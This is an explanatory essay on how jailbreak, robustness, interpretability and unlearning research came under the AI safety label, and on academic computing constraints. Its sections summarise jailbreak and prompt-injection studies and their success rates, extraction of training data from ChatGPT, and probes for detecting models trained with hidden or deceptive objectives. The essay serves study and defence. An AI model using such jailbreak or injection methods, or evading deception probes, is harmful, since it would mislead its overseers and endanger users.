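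To test this, they took 32 harmful requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to probe their own models, applied 30 kinds of attack and labelled the responses by hand. GPT-4 answered one of the 32 when asked plainly. The best single attack got answers to 94%, and for every request at least one attack worked, on both GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. On 317 further requests that the researchers had not looked at beforehand, at least one of the three best attacks worked for 96% of requests on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude. When they reversed the key instruction in an attack based on competing objectives, the attack lost its effect, which supports their account of why it worked.

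Two findings by Wei and colleagues suggested that training against known attacks and making models larger would not be enough. Claude v1.3 refused every attack that relied on role play, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but other attacks succeeded on all 32 requests. Some attacks that worked on GPT-4 also failed on the weaker GPT-3.5, which could not understand them. Making a model larger therefore gives attackers new openings unless the safety training expands too. The researchers concluded that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a simple filter will miss a disguised request that the model can read.

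Their evidence is limited because they could not see how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models, so they could confirm their explanation only indirectly. They also counted any on-topic answer as a success without checking its accuracy. *Jailbroken* has nevertheless shaped later work. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the two causes proposed in *Jailbroken* as the prominent hypothesis, but adds that the reasons safeguards fail are still "insufficiently understood".

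### "They pull you back in"

Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, who had helped develop one of the first certified defences in 2017, was the best-known robustness specialist among the academics on Zou's team. In a December 2023 talk, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, he said he had worked on adversarial attacks for quite a while and thought he was finally out, "but just when you think you're out, they pull you back in".

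That was a joke at the start of a talk, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the rest of what he said. He presented jailbreaks as "this exact same problem" that he had spent ten years trying to fix in computer vision, with little or no progress. He did not mention a grant or a change in his views on extinction. He said that safety training covers up a model's harmful knowledge without erasing it.

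The funding of the 2023 papers partly supports this account. Zou and colleagues thank DARPA (the US military's research agency), the Air Force, the Army and the National Science Foundation, and the award numbers suggest that all the awards predate ChatGPT. Wei and colleagues list the National Science Foundation, the Simons Foundation, Google and Meta among their funders, but no funder that specializes in AI safety. However, Zou and Wang, the first two names on the Carnegie Mellon paper, were both affiliated with the Center for AI Safety, which provided computing for many of the experiments. Kolter may have been interested because of the new target, but the Center's help may explain the paper's timing and scale.

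Kolter also asked whether anybody should care. His example on stage was instructions for stealing a car, which are easy to find online, and he admitted that getting a chatbot to repeat them was not a big problem. He thought a company could reasonably decide that defending against this was not worth it. He was more worried about language models inside larger systems that read emails or web pages, because a stranger can hide instructions there that the user may never see. The user is then the victim, which is a much more familiar problem for security researchers than a user misusing his own chatbot.

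### A common yardstick

By early 2024 there were many attacks on language models and no good way to compare them. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, found at least nine different test procedures in earlier papers, which rarely compared the same methods. They wrote from the Center for AI Safety, the University of Illinois, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Microsoft. Their measure is the attack success rate:

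$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

Here y is a harmful behaviour, such as writing a program that secretly records what someone types. The attack method g produces N attempts, x₁ to x_N, to make the model f exhibit y. T is the length of the response, and the classifier c gives 1 if the response exhibits y and 0 otherwise. If 40 of 100 attempts work, the rate is 40%.

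Earlier researchers had each chosen their own values for the formula's T, the length of the response, and c, the method of judging it. Many looked for stock phrases of refusal, so cutting a response off early could change the result. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing T alone could move the success rate by up to 30%, enough to reverse a ranking. They fixed T at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and trained a new classifier, which agreed with human judgements on 93% of their test responses, compared with 88% for GPT-4 and 70% for phrase matching.

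HarmBench contains 510 behaviours, 110 of which involve an image. The researchers had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, and then wrote behaviours that they thought would break laws or widely held norms. They tried to include requests that a search engine could not answer. One of them spent ten minutes searching for each of 20 requests from two older collections and found answers to about half, but found none for 20 requests that came with specific context. If a model clearly attempts to comply, the attack counts as a success even if the result doesn't work, so that a model isn't rated safe merely because it is incompetent.

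They then ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model did badly against at least one attack. Robustness did not depend on size within a family of models but differed a good deal between families, so how a developer trained a model mattered more than its size.

HarmBench also brought adversarial training, the most durable defence from earlier work on images, into alignment. This training had been used to teach image models to give the same answer to nearly identical inputs. Mazeika and colleagues used it to prevent a chatbot from producing certain outputs whatever the input, by repeatedly attacking the model during training and teaching it to refuse. The kind of attack used in training succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat. The model lost some conversational ability,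 scoring 6.0 where a comparable model scored 6.5, and it improved less against attacks unlike those it had trained on. Averaged over the whole set of attacks, it came third, behind two ordinary versions of Llama 2.

HarmBench's shared score let robustness researchers contribute to safety without changing how they worked. Hendrycks, one of the HarmBench team, had hoped in 2022 that benchmarks would attract such researchers, and HarmBench borrowed some of its behaviours and rules from the Center's 2023 contest. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes HarmBench as a remedy for fragmented and inconsistent safety tests that also lets researchers develop attacks and defences together. But the score combines seven categories of harm, from chemical and biological weapons to harassment and copyright infringement, so a model's average can improve without the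 model becoming any safer in the category that most concerns people who fear a catastrophe.

### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Some of the people who brought the two fields together soon had doubts about the result. In 2025, Rando, Zhang, Carlini and colleagues warned in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that another decade of work might not produce meaningful progress. Carlini had also worked on the 2023 paper that found the chatbot threat model more clear-cut. The two claims are compatible because it is clearer what the attacker may do, since everything is allowed, but much less clear whether an attack has succeeded. For example, even a person reading supposed bomb-making instructions usually can't tell whether the bomb would work.

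Without a limit, researchers also lose the fair comparisons and occasional proofs that a fixed ε allowed, and Rando and colleagues see little hope of building defences on principled foundations. Some researchers now also let the attacker retrain the model, which would have been pointless with an image classifier because anyone can ruin one by retraining it.

Testing has become harder too. For images, automatic attacks were better than people at finding the worst-case input, so the inventor of a defence could run a strong attack overnight. For language, Rando and colleagues report that skilled people still find more damaging inputs than any algorithm does, although Kolter had expected otherwise, saying in 2023 that optimisation should be strictly better than manual effort. A team that tests its defence only with algorithms can therefore easily overestimate its strength.

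Judges such as the one in HarmBench cause further problems. Most are language models, so an attack that works on the chatbot may also work on the judge. Some count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even if it is useless. A defence that used the same judge to block its own outputs would get a perfect score by definition. Mazeika and colleagues had foreseen part of this and kept back a separate classifier and most of the behaviours for final tests. This makes it harder to tune a method to the score but doesn't remove the judge's errors.

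Rando and colleagues answer several objections, including that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. They agree that attacks on real products are worth demonstrating, but they want researchers to state whether a paper aims to do that or to advance scientific understanding. For scientific understanding, they recommend narrow, well-defined problems like the old image benchmark. Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial images, because a chatbot only has to avoid producing certain things, while a classifier must still say "cat" when there is a cat. They reply that dangerous knowledge can come out in many forms, including pieces that look innocent separately. Their reply seems right for information, but less so for outputs that are harmful in themselves, such as threats.

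### What companies' defences have achieved

In 2023 the companies mostly responded to the attacks with patches. Zou and colleagues warned OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, but Kolter had the impression that the companies changed little beyond blocking the exact text printed in the paper. Later that year the attacks briefly stopped working on ChatGPT, which would start to answer and then withdraw the answer. Kolter guessed that OpenAI had added a moderation system and then removed it because it got in the way of ordinary users. On the day Meta released Llama Guard, a model that labels content as safe or unsafe, his group found text that made it label anything safe. Meta had not claimed that the model would resist such attacks.

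By 2025 companies relied on several layers of protection, such as input and output filters combined with further safety training. Rando and colleagues accept that these measures have clearly helped to protect users and that newer models are generally harder to attack. But they think the field has "barely improved" in the worst case, and most models would still produce harmful text under attack.

A company can make its chatbot much harder to attack on average and still leave it vulnerable to a persistent attacker. To use invented numbers, suppose an attacker knows ten independent methods, each of which works on 20% of requests. Trying all ten will succeed on about 89% of requests. If the company halves each method's success rate to 10%, trying all ten will still succeed on about 65%. Real methods are not independent, so the true figures would differ, but a company that reports the average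 success rate of single attacks will make its chatbot look safer than it is against someone who tries many.

A model that resists attack techniques one at a time can fail when they are combined. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested this and reports that the results support Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalization. Layers of filters also make outside checks harder. Companies change their systems without announcing it, so an academic who finds that an old attack has stopped working often can't tell whether the model became more robust or the company just blocked that attack.

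## How did interpretability and privacy research come under the safety name?

A jailbreak shows that a chatbot can misbehave, but not what information the model contains or how it produced its answer. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what a model computes, and privacy researchers, who study what a model retains from its training data, already had methods for such questions. Language models gave both groups a new use for those methods, and some of the researchers began calling this work safety research.

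### From explaining a decision to looking for deception

Early explanation methods served people who relied on a model's decisions or were affected by them. LIME, a 2016 method that fits a simple model around a single prediction, could show a loan applicant that her short credit history counted against her. LIME uses only the original model's outputs, which isn't enough for a safety researcher who worries about a model that behaves well only during testing. Such a model's outputs would look fine in tests, so the researcher wants to examine its internals.

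A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at every layer. Researchers look for features (patterns in the activations that correspond to a concept) and circuits (groups of components that do one job together). For example, a model that reads "ABABA" can predict "B" because some components locate an earlier "A" and others identify what came after it.

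Studies of this kind began without any connection to AI safety. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace them to researchers in natural language processing, who by 2016 were examining how networks represent linguistic structure. These researchers often used probes, simple classifiers that learn to predict a property of the text, such as a word's part of speech, from the network's activations. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, though the model may not use it. The researchers had a popular workshop from 2018 and their own track at the field's main conference from 2020.

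Chris Olah first used the term "mechanistic interpretability" publicly in 2020, in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers on computer vision models. He wanted to distinguish his work on circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to a prediction. Many researchers had begun to distrust those maps. Some of the group moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021. They compared their work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

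The people who joined them often came from outside machine learning, and many thought that language models might threaten human survival. They mostly shared results on forums such as LessWrong, and some opposed formal publication because it might speed up dangerous capabilities. Many language researchers didn't know this community existed. When this community began publishing at academic conferences, the language researchers complained that it was reinventing methods such as probing.

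By 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe had identified four meanings of "mechanistic" in use. Strictly, it describes research that finds the causes inside a model that turn an input into an output. More loosely, it covers any study of a model's internals. Some people used it for all of the newer community's work, and others for all interpretability research. One popular guide to the field classified a technique for swapping activations between runs of a model as mechanistic, but did not apply the label to the paper it credited with the technique.

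The older group increasingly adopted the word too. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this to incentives: students wanted to work on mechanistic interpretability, and charities linked to effective altruism had given millions of dollars in grants for it. This looks like relabelling of work whose questions and methods had not changed. But both had published in the older field, and they relied on social media posts and their own knowledge of the people involved, without counting how many researchers changed their vocabulary. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) argues instead that academics have not broadly adopted the term and that both communities shared the goal of AI safety from the start. The second claim is hard to reconcile with a literature that began with questions about grammar.

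### Representation engineering

In October 2023, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) presented a method that used the older techniques for openly safety-related purposes. Eleven of its 21 authors had posts at the Center for AI Safety. The others included Kolter and his Carnegie Mellon colleague Matt Fredrikson, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford, and Dawn Song.

The method begins with pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as honesty. The researcher records the model's activations for each input and looks for a direction that separates the two kinds. In the simplest version, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this direction is the average difference, and the researcher can add it to the activations while the model is writing:

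$$v=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(h(x_i^{+})-h(x_i^{-})\big),\qquad h'=h+\alpha v$$

Here x⁺ and x⁻ are the honest and dishonest inputs in each of k pairs, h is the list of activations at a chosen layer, and α sets how strongly v is added. Suppose h had only two numbers, (3, 1) for honest inputs and (1, 1) for dishonest ones. Then v is (2, 0), and adding it raises the first number, the only one that changes with honesty. A researcher can also monitor a model by checking how far its activations point along v.

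Zou, Phan and colleagues presented this as an alternative to circuits. They doubted that circuits could fully explain a network, partly because some networks still work after researchers remove entire layers. Using the method to control honesty improved a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points. They also applied it to power-seeking and harmful requests, and to fairness and memorised text, which trustworthy machine learning had studied for years. The paper ends with an "X-Risk Sheet" about the work's effect on advanced AI and its balance between safety and capabilities. The Center's concerns therefore appear in a paper that several robustness professors co-wrote, though not all of them necessarily shared those concerns.

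Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the older group's workshop, publicly called the work important but complained that it ignored about five years of earlier research. The paper mentions probes, but only in a few sentences. Probing and representation engineering both look for a concept in the activations, often as a direction. The newer work concentrated on concepts such as lying and power-seeking, and put more emphasis on changing the model's behaviour.

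### Can these methods detect a deceptive model?

As the purpose of interpretability research changed, so did its tests. The LIME paper had tested whether explanations helped people recognize a bad classifier. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and used a blind auditing game to assess eight techniques for auditing it.

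The results so far are mixed. Barez and colleagues, an international group led from Oxford, report that researchers have used activations to detect planted deceptive behaviour that ordinary tests missed. But such behaviour, like a planted trojan, may be easier to find than deception that arose by itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that lie-detecting probes are reasonably accurate but struggle when the deception is sophisticated or the model has learned to evade them.

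Directions like v often work less well on tasks that are related to, but distinct from, the one that produced them. Barez and colleagues think this suggests that the directions capture surface patterns instead of the concept itself. They warn that a direction that stops working produces no error message. One 2026 study gave tools for reading activations to AI agents that audit other models. The tools brought no clear improvement over sending the model questions and reading its answers.

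The new purpose also requires more complete explanations. An explanation of a refused loan is useful if it identifies the main reason, even if it leaves out minor ones. But a developer who wants to rule out deception needs to know that nothing is missing. Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that has examined 30% of a model's computation and found no circuit for deception, though one could be in the other 70%. They also mention small networks trained on a mathematical task. One team published an explanation of them in 2023, a second team found it incomplete in 2024 and offered another, and a third team found both incomplete in 2025. Large models are much harder to explain. One recent technique can take thousands of hours of chip time for a model with 9 billion weights, which is far smaller than the leading systems. Barez and colleagues recommend interpretability as one safeguard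 among several. Most of them work on the subject, so they have little reason to understate what it can do.

### From deleting a person's data to removing dangerous knowledge

Machine unlearning began as a response to privacy law. European and Californian rules gave people rights over their data, and a company might have to remove a person's record from a model already trained on it. Suppose a hospital trains a model on 10,000 records and one patient withdraws hers. The hospital could delete the record and retrain on the other 9,999, but retraining a large model takes a lot of computation. Unlearning is meant to give an equivalent result with less computation.

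Yoon, Jun and No (2026), of Yonsei University in South Korea, set out the formal definition in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*. Let D be the training data and F the part to forget. One common version requires that, for every set S of possible models,

$$\Pr[\mathrm{Unlearn}(D,F)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathrm{Train}(D\setminus F)\in S]+\delta,$$

and that the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. D∖F is the data without F, and δ is a small allowance for failure. The formula closely resembles the definition of differential privacy, but here the comparison is with a model that never saw F. The hospital's model could still predict the patient's illness correctly, as long as a model trained on the other 9,999 records would do so too.

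In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, Berkeley, MIT, the data company Scale AI and elsewhere applied unlearning to a different problem. Refusal training leaves harmful knowledge in a chatbot, where a jailbreak can reach it, but a jailbreak could not extract knowledge the model had lost. The benchmark, whose name stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, measures how much of this knowledge a model has.

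It consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and the rest on cybersecurity. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop. Academics and consultants wrote them from accounts of how an attack would proceed. In cybersecurity, for example, an attacker gathers information about a target, builds a weapon, breaks in and keeps control without being noticed.

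A public list of questions about building weapons could help attackers, so Li and colleagues asked about knowledge that comes before the dangerous step, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and lawyers reviewed the set under US export controls. The team removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish but tested models on them privately. Models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public set seems a reasonable stand-in for more dangerous knowledge.

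Li and colleagues also proposed an unlearning method, which they based on representation engineering. It adjusts some of the model's weights to make this quantity small:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{dangerous text}}\,\lVert h_{\text{new}}-c\,u\rVert^2\;+\;\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary text}}\,\lVert h_{\text{new}}-h_{\text{old}}\rVert^2$$

Here h_new and h_old are the activations of the altered and original models at one layer, u is a fixed random direction, c is a scale, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. On dangerous text, the first term pushes the activations towards a large, meaningless pattern that later layers can't use. The second term keeps the activations as they were on ordinary text.

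The method cut accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions to close to the 25% expected from guessing, while mostly preserving general ability. It also removed harmless knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. The team did not try to remove the chemistry knowledge because it was unsure the benefit would justify the damage to general ability.

Li and colleagues then checked whether the knowledge was gone. Probes on the unlearned models did only slightly better than chance. Li and colleagues also tested an early version of the method with the automatic attack that Zou, Wang and colleagues had published the year before. The attack got answers from the original model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps. This test used only two questions, and Li and colleagues said their work did not address people who retrain a model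 after downloading it.

The motive had changed from protecting an individual's right to her data to preventing mass harm. The 2024 version of the WMDP paper opens with the White House's executive order on AI, while a later copy cites the AI Action Plan of 2025 for the same danger. One of the paper's two lead authors had a doctoral fellowship in "AI existential safety". The techniques remained similar enough that *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) tested a single method on both WMDP and a benchmark for removing text from the Harry Potter books and BBC News.

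### Does unlearning remove the knowledge?

Yoon and colleagues object to using one word, "unlearning", for both goals. WMDP specifies a subject to suppress, with no set F to delete and no retrained model for comparison. Somebody also has to decide where the subject ends, since a model that must "forget" bomb-making might lose only step-by-step instructions, or much of chemistry as well. A model that refuses every question on a topic can score well on forgetting, even though a model that had never seen the data might answer some of them. Yoon and colleagues object to what researchers promise, whereas some privacy researchers are uneasy about the safety framing as a whole. Others also dispute how to use the word. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) calls for two terms, while *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that the field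 should concentrate on a model's outputs.

Later evidence suggests that many unlearning methods hide knowledge without removing it. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which rephrasing a question, asking in another language or using a jailbreak recovered supposedly forgotten content, all of which an attacker could do through an ordinary chat window. Other researchers found that a little further training restored the content. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing methods fail when a model is compressed to 4 bits per weight, and *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) refers to a growing body of work in which removal does not survive later training.

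These last failures matter most for models that anyone can download. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can control the compression and repeat the unlearning after any further training.

Keeping dangerous text out of the training data may be a more durable approach. Barez and colleagues describe models with 6.9 billion weights that were trained this way and stayed resistant after 10,000 steps of further training on text about biological threats. But the developer has to train the model from scratch, and a model that can search the web may find the missing information there.

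WMDP has become a common test of how much a model knows. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four recent models scored between 78% and 86% on the biology questions. Li and colleagues had warned that a high score doesn't mean a model is dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine facts into a working plan. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also warns that differences in scores don't directly show differences in the ability to misuse chemistry.

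### Memorised text as a test of alignment

Privacy researchers had also studied memorisation, in which a language model repeats parts of its training text. If the text includes somebody's home address, a stranger may be able to get it from the model. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) measured how much text an attacker could extract without knowing what was in the training data. They worked at Google DeepMind, four American universities and ETH Zurich. Existing techniques recovered gigabytes of text from models without safety training, but did not work well on ChatGPT.

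Nasr and colleagues then found an attack that made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and produce training data at 150 times its normal rate. They concluded that current alignment techniques do not eliminate memorisation. The increase shows how much ordinary use can understate the problem, but how often the attack succeeds also depends on the normal rate. If a chatbot normally repeated training text in one answer out of 100,000 (an invented figure), the attack would raise this to 150 out of 100,000, or 0.15%.

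Nasr's team followed the same basic procedure as earlier privacy research, querying a model and checking whether its output matched text it could have learned from. But the leaked data was now also evidence about safety training. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis by team member A. Feder Cooper, calls this the first large-scale extraction from an aligned model inside a commercial product. Extraction is better for testing safety training than for finding deception, because researchers can compare an output with known text but have no comparable way to check a model's goals.

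## Did scarce computing power push academics toward testing language models?

Jailbreaking a chatbot, extracting its training text and probing its activations require access to a model that somebody else has trained, through a paid interface or a downloaded copy, but not the machines that produced it. Academics who couldn't afford to train large language models may have moved towards AI safety because they could still afford evaluation, attacks, analysis of open models, and small-scale fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further. This explanation doesn't require them to have changed their minds about the risks of AI.

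### What each kind of work costs

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) estimated how long it takes to train existing models on the hardware that academics have. The researchers timed a few training steps on each set of GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) and used those times to estimate the length of a full training run. With four A100 GPUs and well-chosen settings, an open language model with 1 billion weights would take 18 days to train, and one with 6.9 billion would take 170.

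They also reported that reserving a machine with eight A100s from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000, or $1.85 per GPU per hour. The table below uses that 2024 price. Its last two rows also use invented figures of one GPU for one day to fine-tune a model and $10 per million tokens of chatbot output. The benchmark is HarmBench, with one 512-token answer to each of its 510 harmful requests.

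| Task | Computing | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model with 1 billion weights | 72 GPU-days | $3,200 |
| Train a model with 6.9 billion weights | 680 GPU-days | $30,000 |
| Fine-tune the larger model | 1 GPU-day (assumed) | $45 |
| Put HarmBench's requests to a commercial chatbot | 261,000 tokens | $2.60 |

Each row covers a single run, but real projects need many. A serious red-teaming study would try several attacks on each request and pay for a judge to read the answers. Even a thousand times as many answers would cost about $2,600, less than training the smallest model once. By 2024, training a widely used commercial model could cost tens of millions of dollars.

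Few academics pay these prices directly. Of the 50 researchers whom Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed in April 2024, 85% had no budget for cloud computing. They used their universities' machines, where a typical researcher could have four GPUs for a few days, long enough for a one-day fine-tuning run but not a 170-day training run. Spending more on hardware mostly shortens training. Two gaming GPUs would cost $4,000 and train the 1-billion-weight model in 108 days, while four H100s, a newer chip, would cost $130,000 and take 8 days.

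Khandelwal and colleagues argued that academics give up on training too easily. Their settings cut the computing for that model from 192 GPU-days to 72. Only 17% of their respondents trained models from scratch, and all of those models had fewer than 1 billion weights. Some groups may therefore have avoided training because they believed it was impossible.

### How far behind are universities?

The gap in computing power between universities and companies opened well before ChatGPT. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined 650 notable models worldwide and identified those that used the most computing power for their time. University labs built about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with more than a billion weights released in 2022, companies working alone built 16 and universities working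 alone built one.

The gap has not closed since. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, report that companies produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, and that Epoch AI, an institute that tracks the field, identified none from academia. For the computing power available to academics, they still cite the 2024 survey's figure of four GPUs.

*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences. Among papers that gave enough detail, the median speed of the hardware rose about fourteenfold between 2020 and 2025, mostly because researchers got newer chips. Allen and Taufer say that the computing used to train notable models doubles about every five months, which would be roughly a 4,000-fold increase over five years. That figure measures total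 computation, which also grows when a company trains for longer, and Chen's sample includes industry papers, so the two increases aren't directly comparable. Still, academics could have much faster machines than in 2020 and be further behind companies.

American universities also differ widely in how much they spend on computing research. Allen and Taufer cite an annual survey of computing departments in which research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year, while spending near the bottom hardly changed. If a shortage of computing power were the main reason for the move to safety, the poorer departments should have moved first. But the best-known early papers came from Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, which are among the richest. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because famous departments get more attention whatever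 they work on, and even those departments were poor compared with Google.

### What did academics do about it?

Besiroglu and colleagues found that academics adapted as the hypothesis predicts. Across 25 areas of machine learning, the share of papers written only by academics fell as papers mentioned large-scale computing more often. Researchers also began to study models that companies had released. At NeurIPS, the number of papers that studied Google's language model BERT more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, reaching 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers.

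People called that work "BERTology". It had much in common with later safety research, since researchers took a company's model and studied what it had learned and where it failed, but almost nobody called it AI safety. A shortage of computing can explain why academics studied other people's models, but not why they later used the word "safety". The shortage was also already severe several years before the change of name, so it cannot be the only cause.

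Besiroglu and colleagues even expected academics to scrutinize large models less, because companies would not share their best ones. They underestimated how much researchers could do with a chat interface and a few good open models. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied papers about large general-purpose models at eight conferences from 2022 to 2024 and found that researchers used Meta's open Llama models most.

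In *Choose Your Weapon*, Togelius and Yannakakis (2023) gave openly strategic advice to fellow academics who despaired of competing with OpenAI and DeepMind. They suggested analysing public models, either by looking for the mechanisms inside them or by "incessantly finding ways to break them", which they considered valuable to science and society. This is close to interpretability and red-teaming. But it was one of about a dozen options, along with building very small models, founding a company and working on problems that few people care about yet. Both men work on AI for video games and said they mostly followed their own advice to find a niche. So a shortage of computing power pushes people away from training large models, but only some of the many alternatives lead to safety.

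### Other reasons to study language models

Researchers may have turned to language models simply because the field was excited about them. According to Hao and colleagues, papers on large general-purpose models rose from 2% of all accepted papers in 2022 to 35% in 2024. Only 13% of these papers were about training a model from scratch, while 49% were about models in use, a category that includes safety and robustness. Academics led about three-quarters of the papers.

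If scarce computing pushed academics toward testing language models, company researchers with more hardware should have done visibly different work. Hao and colleagues found no clear difference between the number of GPUs reported in academic and industry papers, which was typically four. But only about one paper in six gave a number, and many first authors, when asked directly, said they had used more than they had published. In Chen and colleagues' sample, papers with an industry author reported hardware about 85% more powerful than other papers did, after allowing for year, venue and topic. The evidence is mixed. Company researchers probably did have more computing, but many of them also published studies that a university would have had enough computing to run.

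Citations might have mattered too, and researchers did not need a huge cluster to earn them. In Chen's data for 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84% to 90% of all the reported computing power but only 27% to 32% of the citations. Using ten times as much computing power was associated with a rise of about 3.5 points in a paper's citation percentile. This is a correlation, and it is not specific to safety papers. It suggests that work on a popular subject could be well cited without much computing power, which would have attracted researchers with plenty of GPUs as well as those with few.

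Some safety research also takes a lot of computing power. If the chips are comparable, one of the newer interpretability techniques can use more GPU time on a single model than the 1,728 hours it takes to train the 1-billion-weight model. The automatic jailbreak attack of 2023 relied partly on computing from the Center for AI Safety. Adversarial training is computationally demanding too, because every update needs an attack first. Chen and colleagues also found that papers on datasets and evaluation reported more powerful hardware than the median paper. Their measure misses the evaluations that need the least hardware, though, because a study that only queries a commercial chatbot usually has no GPUs to report.

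If scarce computing power influences what safety researchers study, it should favour attacks over defences, and tests of a chatbot's answers over studies of its internals. A group that had spent years on adversarial training would have had enough computing power to attack a large language model long before it had enough to defend one. Reviewers had already made attack papers easier to publish, which also favoured attacks.

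Existing surveys of researchers don't show whether scarce computing power pushed them toward testing language models. Khandelwal and colleagues asked academics what hardware they had, what they used it for and how satisfied they were. Most would have run experiments that needed more computing power if they could, so they did feel the shortage. Hao and colleagues asked 229 first authors about the resources behind particular papers. Neither survey shows why anyone chose a topic, and nor does the Center for AI Safety's survey of its cluster's users. A better survey would ask researchers what they would have worked on if they had had a thousand GPUs, because those who would have chosen the same topic were not pushed into it by a shortage.

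### Computing in exchange for a safety topic

Free computing offered only for certain topics could have more directly affected what researchers called their work. The US government's version is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), through which federal agencies and companies give researchers computing time, data and models. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot in January 2024, after an executive order by President Biden. The first call for proposals opened that month and ran until 1 March (Dillon, 2024, *NAIRR Pilot Takes Flight with First Call for AI-Related Research Proposals*).

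The NAIRR Pilot's instructions to applicants gave priority to "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI". They listed testing and evaluation, reliability, bias control, interpretability, privacy, resistance to adversarial attacks, and ways to ensure that models follow societal values and safety guarantees. Reviewers would give only secondary consideration to projects in areas such as health care. The list covers nearly all of trustworthy machine learning, so a robustness group could propose the research it was already doing, and had a good reason to describe it as safe AI.

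The pilot probably had little effect, because so few groups benefited. The first round supported 35 projects, 27 of them on NSF-funded machines, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* reported that reviewers had approved 50, but NSF's director said there were not yet enough resources for that many. By mid-May the call had also widened beyond its original priority. The University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024) lists safety, reliability, security and privacy as one area among five, alongside cancer treatment and agriculture. The jailbreak papers of 2023 were already out, so the pilot cannot have started the move to safety, though it may have encouraged it.

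The programme has since become more permanent. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to GovExec (2026), but in September NSF set up an operations center for it and said the programme had supported more than 800 research projects. Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026) puts the award at $35 million over five years and includes "interpretability, security and trust" among NAIRR's goals. GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* says the money is for running the programme and cannot buy infrastructure, so the new center will not by itself add many GPUs. Its help may also go mainly to universities that already do well. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023 the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on the national systems that NSF supports.

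### When AI systems do the testing

Testing chatbots by hand suited universities because it depended more on ideas and students' time than on hardware. AI systems that test other AI systems could remove some of that advantage. Suppose a student can write 50 attempted jailbreaks in a day, while an automated tester makes 50,000 attempts of 5,000 tokens each. At $10 per million tokens, those attempts cost $2,500. That is affordable once, but a careful study would repeat it for every model and every defence. A company that tests its own model pays only what its chips cost to run and can search much further, so academics who took up testing because they lacked computing power could again be at a disadvantage.

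Automation also helps small groups, since three people with a good automated tester can do work that used to take a large team. Rando and colleagues reported in 2025 that skilled people outdo algorithms at finding attacks, and as long as that holds, a clever student remains useful. It is hard to guess how long that will be, and the answer matters more to universities than to companies, which can afford both skilled people and automation.

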